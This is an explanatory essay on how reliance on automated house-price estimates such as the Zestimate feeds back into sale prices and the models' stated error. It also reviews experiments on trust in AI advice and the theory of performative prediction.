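Suppose a seller values a house at $400,000 and then sees an estimate of $420,000. Both figures are probably wrong. If the seller's mistake has nothing to do with the model's, giving weight α to the estimate produces a combined valuation whose error has the variance

(1 − α)² × private error + α² × error of the estimate

When α is 0, the seller keeps all of their own mistake, and when α is 1, they take on all of the model's. In between, the two mistakes partly cancel. The variance is smallest at

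α = private error/(private error + error of the estimate)

A seller who is as accurate as the model should therefore settle on $410,000. If the model's typical error is twice the seller's, the variance of its errors is four times as large, and the seller should give the model's estimate a weight of one fifth.

The right error to use here is the true error, which gives the justified level of reliance. But nobody observes the true error, so Malik and Manzoor assume that people use the one the company publishes:

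reliance = private error/(private error + stated error)

Over-reliance is any reliance above the justified level. In Malik and Manzoor's example, homes are worth about $1 million and people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000. The model's true error is typically $18,700, which justifies a reliance of 22%. Before displaying any estimates, the company measures an error of $20,000 and states that figure, so people start with a reliance of 20%, slightly below the justified level. That reliance cuts the stated error to $16,000, which raises reliance to 28%. The cycle repeats until reliance is 50% and the stated error is $10,000.

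The paper's formulas also give the typical distance from the true value at each level of reliance, if the true error stays the same:

| Reliance | Error in a person's valuation | Error in the sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no estimate) | $10,000 | $4,100 |
| 22% (justified) | $8,800 | $5,200 |
| 50% (actual) | $10,600 | $9,600 |

At 50%, people's valuations are worse than if they had never seen the estimate. They can't tell, because the stated error leads them to expect a typical mistake of only $7,100. In general, an estimate improves a person's valuation as long as they rely on it less than twice as much as is justified.

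Everyone in this example reasons soundly, because someone with two sources that both seem to be off by $10,000 should weight them equally. Their only mistake is believing a figure that the company calculated by the standard method.

Even the justified level of reliance makes sale prices less accurate here, because bargaining removes five-sixths of the variance from people's separate mistakes but none of the error they all got from the model. Sale prices would be most accurate at a reliance of under 5%. A seller still gains from a better first guess, because finding out what buyers will pay takes time and money.

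The assumption that the agent's and the model's mistakes are unrelated is doubtful, because an estate agent who works from comparable sales is using prices that may already contain some of the model's error. Suppose the model made the same mistake on every house in a street, and 15% of it reached their sale prices. A seller who then gives the model's estimate a weight of 15% and the agent's figure a weight of 85% ends up with nearly 28% of the mistake.

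### Do people rely on the Zestimate too much?

Malik and Manzoor put average reliance on the Zestimate at about 15%, well below the 36% to 84% that their rule predicts. That range assumes a stated error of 7%, roughly Zillow's figure for unlisted homes, and is based on surveys they cite in which homeowners misjudged the value of their homes by 5.3% to 16%.

Perhaps many people never look at the estimate, or don't believe it. Malik and Manzoor allow for this by multiplying the rule by an adoption factor between 0 and 1, which would have to be roughly 0.2 to 0.4 here. People who do look may also give the estimate too little weight, since psychologists regularly find that people favour their own first judgement over advice. Or sellers may know more than the surveys suggest, because agents help them. If their valuations are typically off by only 3%, the rule gives 15% without any adjustment.

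If private valuations are off by 5.3%, the justified level of reliance on the Zestimate is about 31%; if they are off by 3%, it is about 12%. People's actual reliance of 15% would be too low in the first case and slightly too high in the second. These figures are rough because the surveys and Zillow measure errors differently, but they show that 15% is not in itself evidence of over-reliance. People can give even an over-confident model less weight than its accuracy justifies.

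### Anchoring and deference to machines

People might also move towards an estimate for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. One is anchoring, where people's judgement tends to shift towards any number they have just seen. In the classic experiment on house prices, Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), students and estate agents toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, with information packs that differed only in the list price. The agents valued the house at about $67,800 on average when the list price was $65,900, and at about $75,200 when it was $83,900. Their average valuation rose by 41% of the increase in list price, and the students' rose by 48%. Few of the agents named the list price among their main considerations.

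The agents in the experiment may have been behaving reasonably, because a list price usually contains some information and they didn't know that the researchers had made this one up. A better way to tell anchoring from sensible weighing is to vary the published error. People who weigh the estimate move less toward it when the error is larger, but the size of the error doesn't affect how far anchored people move.

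If buyers and sellers were purely anchored, they would not rely on the model more as its stated error shrank. The model's mistakes would still get into prices, and it would still look too accurate.

Special deference to computers is another possible explanation, but recent experiments on numerical advice find little of it. Kagawa, Honda and Nosato (2024), in *Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval*, asked 100 people to forecast passenger numbers on the New York subway, then showed them advice labelled by source. Participants moved 44% of the way towards advice from "AI", 46% towards advice from railway employees and 35% towards advice from laypeople. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weights that 69 participants gave to two AI advisers and a human expert did not differ significantly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently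 Wrong?* (2026) describes a mixed literature, in which people trust computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict if and how it is used* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that people had preferences between human and algorithmic advisers, but these had no effect on how persuasive the advice was. Persuasiveness depended on how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was. This finding fits the weighting rule better than it fits deference.

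### Can people use the displayed range?

To apply the rule, a seller has to notice the stated error and understand it. In *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, an earlier version of their working paper, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) describe a Zillow page that shows the estimate prominently at the top and the range in a separate section further down. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of the explanations ordinary users want from AI systems, some participants liked seeing a range of house prices instead of a single figure, but others could not understand the uncertainty until a researcher explained it.

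The Zestimate range is hard to use even for someone who understands statistics, because Zillow doesn't say what share of sales it should contain. For example, a seller whose own valuation is typically off by 5% might see a range of 7% either side of the estimate. If the range covers 90% of sales, the model's typical error is about 4%, and the seller should give the estimate 58% of the weight when combining it with their own valuation. If it covers only half, the typical error is about 10% and the weight should be 19%. These figures assume a bell-shaped spread of errors. A seller who guesses too high a coverage can over-rely on the estimate even without a feedback loop.

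Malik and Manzoor's data don't establish that a narrower Zestimate range leads people to rely on the estimate more, although their theory depends on this. They say they find that reliance varies with the width of the range, but their regressions instead test whether the effect of an error in the estimate varies with the home's floor area and value. The width of the range appears only in a table of averages.

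### What displayed confidence does in experiments

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and its percentage confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the researchers varied how confident it appeared:

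| Average stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Adoption of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 57% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

People relied more on the AI when it appeared more confident, although it was no more accurate. Only 26% of people using the over-confident AI noticed that anything was wrong. Users of the over-confident AI followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for users of the well-calibrated AI. The advice improved their accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 points for the well-calibrated group.

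Such experiments often measure over-reliance by whether people follow wrong advice. For prices, over-reliance is defined differently, because every price estimate is wrong by some amount, and someone who relies on a good model only as much as is justified will still sometimes lose money.

Other studies find smaller effects, or none. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Those who believed the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate gave it about 3 points more weight, and those who were 10 points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 3 points less. Both correlations go in the direction the rule predicts, but neither came from changing what people saw. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence made users of a breast-cancer system agree with it less,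 while high confidence raised their trust only slightly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

Most of these systems display a percentage, but a house price comes with a range, and the evidence on ranges is weaker. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, ran the experiment closest to house pricing. They asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to guess the rents of flats in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's estimate. Some saw only the estimate, and others also saw a curve showing its uncertainty, with a standard deviation of either $80 or $250.

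The people who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model, as the rule predicts. But those who saw a wide curve ended up at least as close as those who saw no uncertainty. The differences between the groups fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so the study only weakly supports the rule.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) had a much larger sample of 17,615 people in 12 studies, most of them about sports results. In 11 of the studies, people were more likely to follow advice that came with an interval, though not always significantly. The width of the interval made no difference, but this is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. The narrower interval had a 75% chance of containing the answer and the wider one 95%, so both could describe the same uncertainty, and a sensible reader would have no reason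 to treat them differently.

If adding any range makes advice more persuasive, a platform can increase reliance on its advice by displaying one. The effect may be less consistent outside the laboratory. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers using a tool that estimated their earnings, found that different ways of showing uncertainty had uneven effects on trust and reliance.

People may use a range more crudely than the weighting rule assumes. Kagawa and colleagues found that people tended to ignore advice when their own guess already fell inside its range. Suppose an owner thinks a house is worth $450,000, and Zillow shows an estimate of $410,000 with a range from $360,000 to $460,000. The owner may see no reason to change their guess. If reliance by earlier buyers and sellers has narrowed the range to between $375,000 and $445,000, the same guess falls outside it, and the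 owner may feel pressure to revise it. An over-confident range could therefore increase reliance even among people who never think about its width.

### Can people learn to discount it?

People can learn to correct for an over-confident model if they find out often enough that it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were correct from its stated confidence alone. Each person made 50 judgements and found out after each one whether the AI had been correct. Among those with an over-confident AI, the share of correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

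A homeowner who sells once every ten years would need 500 years to complete 50 trials. Selling more often would not solve the problem either, because comparing estimates with sale prices reveals only the stated error. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out the true outcome late or never.

Telling people about the problem helps only partly. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over-confident and gave them feedback after each practice task. This time, 74% of those with the over-confident AI recognised the problem, but their final results did not improve. They lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and began to reject good advice.

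Fu and colleagues found that users respond less to a house's Zestimate when the Zestimates of comparable houses nearby were far from those houses' actual list or sale prices. This resembles learning, and Fu and colleagues count it as a safeguard because people rely less on the model when they can see its mistakes. It is also the best housing evidence that reliance responds to accuracy and is not just anchoring. But if the neighbours relied on their Zestimates, their sale prices will be close to those estimates, which will hide the model's mistakes and lead the next seller to rely on it more.

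### If everyone knew about the loop

Malik and Manzoor also consider sellers who understand the loop and somehow know the true error. These sellers use the true error in the weighting rule instead of the stated error, so they don't rely on the model more when its stated error shrinks. In the example above, their reliance stays near 22% instead of climbing to 50%. The model is still over-confident at that level of reliance, with a stated error of about $15,600 against a true error of $18,700, but the sellers are not misled by it.

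Knowing about the loop doesn't make people stop contributing to it. A seller whose reliance is justified still gains from seeing an estimate, which reduces their typical mistake from $10,000 to $8,800. Their sale is only one of perhaps twenty in the next average, so most of the harm from its contaminated price falls on other people. According to Malik and Manzoor, each seller would like the company to hide the estimates of everyone else's homes to keep the training data clean, but nobody gains from having their own estimate hidden. Overfishing is the same kind of problem, because each boat gains from its own catch even though the total catch harms them all.

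Both parts of Malik and Manzoor's claim need qualifying. Hiding other people's estimates improves the training data only if reliance is high enough to raise the true error. Below that level, a well-informed seller might want the neighbours to see their estimates. Some sellers would also gain from hiding their own estimate, since one that is $20,000 too low costs the seller about $3,000 if reliance is 15%. The claim makes sense for sellers who haven't yet seen their estimate, because it is as likely to be too high as too low.

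### What the platform gains from a small error

Zillow is better placed than any seller to estimate the true error, but Malik and Manzoor doubt that it has much reason to. This part of their argument is informal, because their model doesn't include the platform's choices. Zillow earns money by promoting estate agents on its listing pages. A smaller stated error makes its estimates look more useful, which probably brings more visitors and more advertising. To measure the true error, Zillow might have to hide or deliberately distort some estimates, which would make the site less useful.

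Competition adds to the problem because if only one company corrected its published error rate for reliance, it would look less accurate than rivals whose models were no better. With a stated error of 7.2% and a reliance of 15%, a rough correction would raise the published figure to about 8.5%. Malik and Manzoor give no evidence of how many visitors the company would lose, though, and many people who check what their house is worth probably never look at the error rate.

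The other argument concerns iBuyers, companies that use pricing models to buy homes, improve them and resell them quickly. An iBuyer spreads its gains and losses over hundreds of homes, so random errors in individual prices matter less to it than to a family selling one house. It also has better data than most owners and wants quick sales, which are easier when everyone accepts the same estimate. Because it resells within months, it needs to predict the next sale price rather than the true value, and the stated error measures how accurately the model predicts sale prices.

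Zillow's experience counts against this argument. It closed its iBuying business after pricing trouble during Covid, before Malik and Manzoor's 2023 preprint. A company that buys homes at its own estimates has a strong reason to find out how wrong they might be, because it loses money when the market moves and homes resell for less than it estimated. The advertising argument is more convincing, since a company that only displays estimates doesn't lose money directly when they are wrong.

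Even so, Zillow doesn't always choose the most flattering figure. It withholds very uncertain estimates, which reduces its coverage, and its displayed ranges widened in June 2021. Malik and Manzoor also mention reputational damage and the threat of regulation as reasons to correct the error, but leave open whether these outweigh the lost advertising.

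## When errors stay inflated and when prices lose touch with value

In the earlier example of a model with a $20,000 error, the stated error shrank and reliance grew until reliance settled at one half. In other markets, this cycle continues until every sale price equals the model's estimate. Malik and Manzoor show that a single ratio determines which outcome occurs.

### Where reliance comes to rest

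The ratio, R, is the error the company measures before it publishes any estimates, divided by the private error. Both are variances, so a typical stated error of $20,000 and a typical private error of $10,000 give an R of 4. A reliance of α then multiplies the stated error by (1 − α)², and the weighting rule turns the new stated error into a new level of reliance:

next reliance = 1/(1 + R × (1 − α)²)

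This holds the true error fixed, which is nearly right when the errors of different houses are independent. Starting from no reliance, the formula gives:

| Round | R = 2 | R = 4 | R = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | 53% | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 84% | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 95% | 38% | 21% |
| 10 | 100% | 43% | 21% |

Reliance stops changing when the formula returns the number that went in. Full reliance (α = 1) always does this, because the stated error is then zero and the rule gives all the weight to an estimate that looks perfect. Any other resting point has to satisfy

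α × (1 − α) = 1/R

The left side is never more than 1/4, so the equation has no solution when R is below 4. This means that if the model's typical stated error before release is less than twice people's own typical error, reliance can only end at 100%. That is the paper's fifth proposition, and it still holds when the sign mistake in the formula for the true error is corrected. With twenty sales in each group, the correction moves the threshold by about 1%.

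When R is above 4, there are two solutions. For R = 6, they are 21% and 79%, and only the lower one is stable. Reliance that starts below 79% settles at 21%. If it starts above 79%, perhaps after a big advertising campaign, it climbs to 100%.

The two solutions merge at 50% when R = 4, which is the value in the paper's own example. Malik and Manzoor say the cycle stopped short of full reliance in that example because the model's original error was large, but it only just stopped. Reliance would take about 95 rounds to reach 49%. If the company had first measured an error of $19,500 instead of $20,000, reliance would have passed 50% and reached 99% by the 27th round.

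The example's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. With a true error of $18,700 and the paper's value for δ, the share of people's disagreement that remains in sale prices, the starting stated error is about $19,100. That is below the threshold, so by the paper's formulas this market should end at full reliance.

A market just below the threshold can look settled for a long time. In the $19,500 case, reliance takes eight rounds to rise from 45% to 55%. The model doesn't define how long a round lasts, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, but if people revise their trust once a year, a researcher with a few years of data would see almost no movement.

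### Over-confidence at every resting point

The paper's fourth proposition states that the model is over-confident wherever reliance comes to rest. At full reliance this is obvious, since the stated error is zero. For the other resting points, combining the weighting rule with the stated-error formula gives

true error − stated error = private error × ((2 − α)/(1 − α) − δ)

With δ at 1/6, the difference is always at least 1.83 times the private error. For example, when R is 6 and people are typically off by $10,000, the model's reported typical error is $19,300 and its true typical error is $24,200.

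The difference doesn't vanish when people hardly use the estimate. Under the weighting rule, people hardly use a model only if its error is very large, and even a little reliance then hides a noticeable amount of that error. This result holds whether or not errors are shared between houses, so it is better supported than the claim that reliance always raises the true error.

### Why a better model can do more harm

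More data and a more powerful model lower R, which makes full reliance more likely. For example, when a model has an R of 6 and people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000, reliance settles at 21% and sale prices are typically $6,000 from the true value. If the company then improves the model until R is 3, the model's true error falls by about 30%, from $24,200 to $16,800, but reliance rises to 100%. Every house then sells for its estimate, so sale prices are typically $16,800 from the true value, almost three times as far as before.

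R also falls when people know less. If a model's stated error is $15,000, reliance is 13% for people who are typically off by $5,000 and 100% for people who are off by $10,000. The buyers and sellers who have the most to gain from an estimate are therefore also the most likely to stop checking it.

This paradox disappears when the model is accurate enough. In this market, bargaining without any estimate brings sale prices to within about $4,100 of the true value, so a model with a typical error below $4,100 brings them closer even at full reliance. Models with typical errors between $4,100 and about $19,600 make sale prices worse, because they are accurate enough that people rely on them fully but less accurate than the market was without them.

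Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) find the same pattern in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, which models people who learn partly from their own effort and partly from an AI system's personal recommendations. Their effort also adds to a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. Better recommendations reduce this effort, so the stock shrinks. The community can settle with plenty of general knowledge or with none. As the recommendations become more accurate, more starting points lead to none, and beyond a certain accuracy all of them do.

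This closely resembles what happens as R falls to 4, although the cause is different. In that model, people judge the AI's accuracy correctly, but they reasonably save themselves effort and ignore the harm to everyone else. In Malik and Manzoor's market, people's private valuations stay as accurate as before, and they stop using them. If owners also stopped forming careful valuations, the private error would rise and R would fall further, so the two mechanisms could reinforce each other.

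*Market Design for AI* (2026) uses the phrase "curse of precision" for a similar effect in writing and other content. As a model improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, so their work carries more of the model's bias into its next training set.

### When some people never use the estimate

Full reliance requires everyone to follow the weighting rule. With Malik and Manzoor's adoption factor to allow for people who ignore the estimate, a market that starts from no reliance settles at these levels:

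| R | Adoption 100% | 95% | 90% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 94% | 87% | 17% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 94% | 39% | 11% |
| 6 | 21% | 19% | 18% | 6% |

Reliance can never exceed adoption, so the stated error never quite falls to zero, but it can still be uninformative. At 90% adoption and an R of 2, the stated typical error is $1,800, while the true one is $13,500.

In the middle row, where R is 3.5, a small drop in adoption, from 95% to 90%, cuts reliance from 94% to 39%. The few people who ignore the estimate keep some independent information in sale prices, so the stated error stays a little higher and everyone else relies on the model a little less. Near the threshold, this is enough to stop reliance from climbing. When R is 3 or less, reliance falls smoothly as adoption falls.

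Low adoption can also remove the over-confidence that the fourth proposition guarantees. If only 20% of people use the estimate and the model's typical error is about half their own, reliance settles at 15% and the model's stated error is slightly larger than its true error.

### When people stop trusting the model

Malik and Manzoor expect full reliance to break down eventually. If the estimates for one kind of house are far too high, sellers who insist on them will find it harder and harder to sell. People will then stop trusting the model, and reliance will drop to zero. The correction has to come from unsold houses. The stated error can't reveal the problem because a company measures it only on completed sales, and at full reliance those sale prices match the estimates perfectly.

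The paper shows this as a simulated cycle in which over-confidence builds up, collapses and builds up again. The swings are milder at 40% adoption than at 90%. Different parts of a market go through the cycle at different times, so a snapshot of the whole market could miss it. The equations leave out the loss of trust, so the simulation illustrates what the authors expect but doesn't test it.

The update rule suggests what would happen if people lost trust in the model. Once they ignore its estimate, sale prices again reflect their own judgement, so the next retraining uses labels the model hasn't influenced, and the company measures the model's true error. If R is 2, people see that error and start relying on the model again, and reliance is back at 95% after five rounds. If R is 6, a loss of trust that pushes reliance below 79% solves the problem permanently, because reliance then falls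 to 21% and stays there.

A small drop in reliance doesn't last. If R is 2 and reliance falls from 100% to 80%, it recovers to 99% after two rounds, because the stated error is still tiny at 80% reliance.

### When similar houses share an error

So far the true error has stayed fixed as reliance rose, but an error that similar houses share grows with reliance. Malik and Manzoor don't work out this case, and the derivation below has no published source. It needs only their weighting rule and the recursion for shared errors.

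Leave out sale noise and unpriced features, and let S be the variance of the new shared error in each round. The true error settles at S/(1 − α²). Multiplying by (1 − α)² gives the stated error:

stated error = S × (1 − α)/(1 + α)

Write s for S divided by the private error. Putting the stated error into the weighting rule gives full reliance as one resting point, as before, and one other:

α = 1/(s − 1)

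This lies between 0 and 1 only if s is above 2. The threshold is now 2 instead of 4, so full reliance is harder to reach. As reliance rises, old errors accumulate, and some of the extra error shows in sale prices. The stated error still falls, but more slowly than if the true error were fixed.

When s = 3 and the typical private error is $10,000, the model's typical error before release is $17,300. If that error stayed fixed, reliance would rise to 100%. With shared errors, reliance stops at 50%, where the model's true error is $20,000 and its stated error is $10,000. Prices remain connected to value, but the model's errors stay larger than they were before anyone used it.

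This assumes that errors have time to build up before reliance changes much. If s is 3 and reliance starts at 95%, it reaches 100% before the old errors have accumulated enough to show. It also assumes that all the error is shared. Errors from unpriced features, like the damp cellar, don't build up, and including them brings back the tipping point. If the starting variance is four times the private error, with a quarter of it from the shared error and the rest from unpriced features, reliance settles at about 40%, but goes to 100% if it ever exceeds 74%.

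More frequent retraining can tip such a market. If tastes follow a random walk, the variance they add is proportional to the time between trainings. A model that its developers retrain once a year and that has an s of 4 settles at a reliance of 33%. If they retrain it every quarter, s falls to 1 and reliance goes to 100%. Fresher data makes the model more accurate at first, and people respond by giving it all the weight. (This ignores the noise from having fewer sales in each quarter, which would raise s somewhat.)

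In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion using a different model, in which an AI system learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that reliably improves what people learn across a broad class of settings, but no such range exists if it updates too quickly.

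### What "random" prices would look like

Malik and Manzoor describe sale prices at full reliance as entirely random and uncorrelated with true value. This happens because the estimates stop changing. If a group of houses starts with the same estimate, each house sells for that amount, and the average of those sale prices becomes the next estimate. Meanwhile, tastes change and true values move away from the fixed price.

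If tastes typically shift a house's value by $10,000 a round, and the estimates are exact when they freeze, the typical error is $50,000 after 25 rounds and $100,000 after 100. Some houses are now overpriced and others underpriced, and no one can tell which from the prices. Houses near a new railway station and houses beside a new motorway both sell for the same as before.

However, prices become unrelated to true values only in the very long run. Suppose true values across a city have a standard deviation of $200,000. After 25 rounds, frozen prices still have a correlation of 0.97 with true values, because mansions are still priced above bungalows. After 400 rounds, the correlation is 0.71.

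The paper's formula keeps the true error about where it was before release, so it doesn't produce randomness. With an R of 2 and a private error of $10,000, sale prices at full reliance are typically off by $13,500, or 1.4% on the paper's million-dollar homes. The claim that prices lose touch with value therefore depends on shared errors, which the paper's derivation leaves out.

Under full reliance, every house would sell for exactly its old estimate. No real housing market can work this way, so full reliance is more useful as the limit that very high reliance approaches. Even at that limit, a model with a good source of information besides recent prices wouldn't freeze.

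If each house's value follows its own random walk, as assumed here, as many rise as fall and the errors average zero across the market. The errors don't cancel out when a change affects every house. Suppose mortgage rates go up and true values fall by 5% everywhere. At a reliance of 90%, the first sale prices afterwards fall by only half a percent, leaving the whole market overpriced by about 4.5%. Nobody has bid prices up, so this isn't a bubble in the usual sense, and the overpricing shrinks as long as reliance is below 100%. But a house-price index would overstate values for a while.

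Malik and Manzoor also accept that part of a market can stay overpriced if the stated error shrinks faster than the estimates correct themselves. They think experts should be able to spot, say, a 5% overpricing that lasts one to three years by comparing supply and demand in similar neighbourhoods. But they are not confident that experts would, and cite research in which managers who dealt in securitised home loans failed to see the 2004–06 bubble.

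### Could errors push all prices up?

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* that overestimates and underestimates both raise prices. In their model, a house's value is the sum of its location's value, which changes with recent sales, and its building's value, which stays fixed.

Suppose a house is worth $400,000, but a model estimates it at $390,000 because it undervalues the kitchen. Buyers see the kitchen when they visit, and the house sells for $400,000. The model doesn't have the information they got from visiting, so it attributes the $10,000 difference to a rise in the location's value and raises its estimates for nearby houses.

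Now suppose the model estimates a house at $410,000 because it overvalues the kitchen. The seller holds out for the estimate and gets it. A neighbour who knows the house was worth only $400,000 concludes that the market has risen, and asks for $10,000 more than the estimate of their own home. When that home sells, the model again raises the value it assigns to the location.

Silaghi and colleagues simulated a square city of about a million houses, each of which sold every 2,000 days on average. Prices rose at a rate roughly proportional to the size of the model's errors, and faster when each sale influenced a wider neighbourhood. They then tried publishing estimates only for homes whose owners opted in, which removes at most half the effect because hiding an estimate prevents overestimates from spreading, but the model still misinterprets the sale of a house it has undervalued.

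They object that Fu and colleagues simply assume that opposite errors cancel. That is a fair description of how the two simulations differ, but the ratchet also depends on a strong assumption that every house sells for the higher of the estimate and the owner's valuation, in a seller's market that never ends. If houses sold for the lower of the two, the same reasoning would push prices down. The ratchet also requires that the model never learns it has misjudged a house, however often that house sells.

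By Zillow's figures, its estimates are about as likely to be above the sale price as below it. This contradicts the strict form of the assumption used in the ratchet model, where no house sells for less than its estimate. A weaker asymmetry is still possible. Malik and Manzoor measured a reliance of 15% by comparing houses whose estimates were about 7% too high with those whose estimates were about 7% too low. They would have found the same difference in sale prices if 31% of each overestimate had passed into the price and none of each underestimate. That would put some upward pressure on prices, though much less than in the simulated city.

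Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026), in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model*, get an upward drift from a different asymmetry, which is that the highest bid wins. Bidders' errors average zero, but the highest of several bids is usually too high. If n bidders make errors spread evenly between −σ and +σ, the winning bid exceeds the home's value on average by

σ × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five bidders and errors of up to 5%, the winning bid is on average 3.3% above the home's value. If the next bidders treat that price as the home's value and make fresh errors around it, the premium compounds. In simulations with errors of up to 15% and no adjustment in the numbers of buyers and sellers, prices grew by an average of 4.3% per period. A model trained on sale prices learns to predict the typical winning bid, and Arbuzov and colleagues warn that publishing its predictions could strengthen the upward drift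 in prices.

The highest offer also wins in Malik and Manzoor's market, but there is no drift, because they define true value as the average sale price, which already includes the premium. Relying on the estimate carries that premium into the next bids, but it also makes bidders disagree less, which shrinks the premium their disagreement adds. Under their price rule, the two effects cancel exactly. For example, if the premium is $10,000 without an estimate and reliance is 50%, bidders take half their valuation from an estimate that includes the premium, which adds $5,000. Their remaining disagreement adds another $5,000, which keeps the total premium at $10,000.

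So the drift needs bidders who copy the last price completely but still disagree about it as much as they did before. They must also never learn that winning bids tend to be too high. The simulations have no mortgages or interest rates to stop the growth. Arbuzov and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism explains Zillow's losses from buying homes, which had several other possible causes.

### What sellers gain and lose

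Full reliance appears at first to benefit sellers. Finding out what buyers will pay takes time and money, and a seller who guesses badly may list too low or stay out of the market. When everyone accepts the same estimate, sellers already know what buyers will pay. The average seller therefore does better as reliance rises, provided that keeping a house on the market for one period costs more than 4% of a typical private error, which is only $400 for an error of $10,000.

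The average does not show how widely outcomes vary. The sixth proposition is that once reliance passes a certain level, valuations and sale prices move further from the true value and sellers' payoffs become less predictable. For valuations that level is the justified reliance, and for sale prices it is lower. Malik and Manzoor describe the change as a market that learns slowly from the crowd turning into a "quick lottery", in which the seller gets a fast sale at whatever price the model happens to produce.

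In the paper's simple model, if sellers are typically off by $10,000 and pay $1,000 a month to keep a house on the market, moving from no estimate to full reliance on a model with an R of 2 raises their average payoff by about $2,750. It also raises the standard deviation of that payoff from $2,700 to $13,500.

A risk-neutral seller, who cares only about the average payoff, always gains, but a risk-averse seller may lose (the seventh proposition). In this example, a seller is worse off if they would give up more than about 25 cents of average payoff to reduce its standard deviation by a dollar. A seller who would give up 50 cents relies fully on any model with a typical error between $8,200 and $19,600, and ends up worse off than with no model.

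These figures probably make the model look better than it is. The paper assumes that the cost of waiting falls as disagreement falls and reaches zero at full reliance, but an owner with an unsold house still pays for its upkeep. The $13,500 also leaves out any shared errors that build up after estimates freeze. But the buyer gains what a seller loses on a low estimate, so much of the harm to sellers is a transfer. The paper treats buyers only in aggregate and doesn't calculate their payoffs.

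The sellers who gain most are impatient, indifferent to risk and good at judging prices themselves, which describes professional investors better than families. Malik and Manzoor call this loosely consistent with the growing presence of investors in American housing, who bought 18% of the homes sold in the third quarter of 2021. Cheap credit and rising rents would also attract investors, so the figure is weak evidence.

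Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market* describes a study in *Marketing Science* by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, New York University and the University of Toronto. They found that the Zestimate benefitted the housing market overall and reduced socioeconomic inequality in housing in Pittsburgh. This is consistent with the seventh proposition, which concerns full reliance. When people rely on an estimate only a little, it can save them time and improve their valuations while adding little of its own error to prices.

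## General results on models that change what they predict

The pricing loop is one example of a model influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such models and proves conditions under which repeated retraining converges. But the theory measures a model's error against outcomes the model helped to cause, so a pricing model can have no error and still contain no information about value.

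### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the company deploys it. For a housing site, D(θ) would be the sale prices that result when people see the estimates of model θ. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, usually the squared error, and the theory scores each model on its own data:

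performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is stable if no other model fits the data from D(θ) better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that model would cause.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point above 50% in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads.

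| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% (stable) | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% (optimal) | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable forecast is exactly right about the coin it produces. The optimal forecast is wrong by ten points, but it has a lower loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

In this theory, "optimal" doesn't mean accurate. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that aim for the optimum directly. On a housing site, this could make things worse, because a model can lower its performative risk by influencing prices more. Fybish and Susnjak describe the opposite case, in which hospitals predict which patients will have to return and then give them extra care. If the care works, the patient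 stays at home and the prediction counts as a mistake.

### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. (The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one into the other.) The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The curvature, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two different models each go through one round of deployment and retraining, then

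distance between them afterwards ≤ (ε × β/γ) × distance before

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, so they converge on a single stable model from any starting point.

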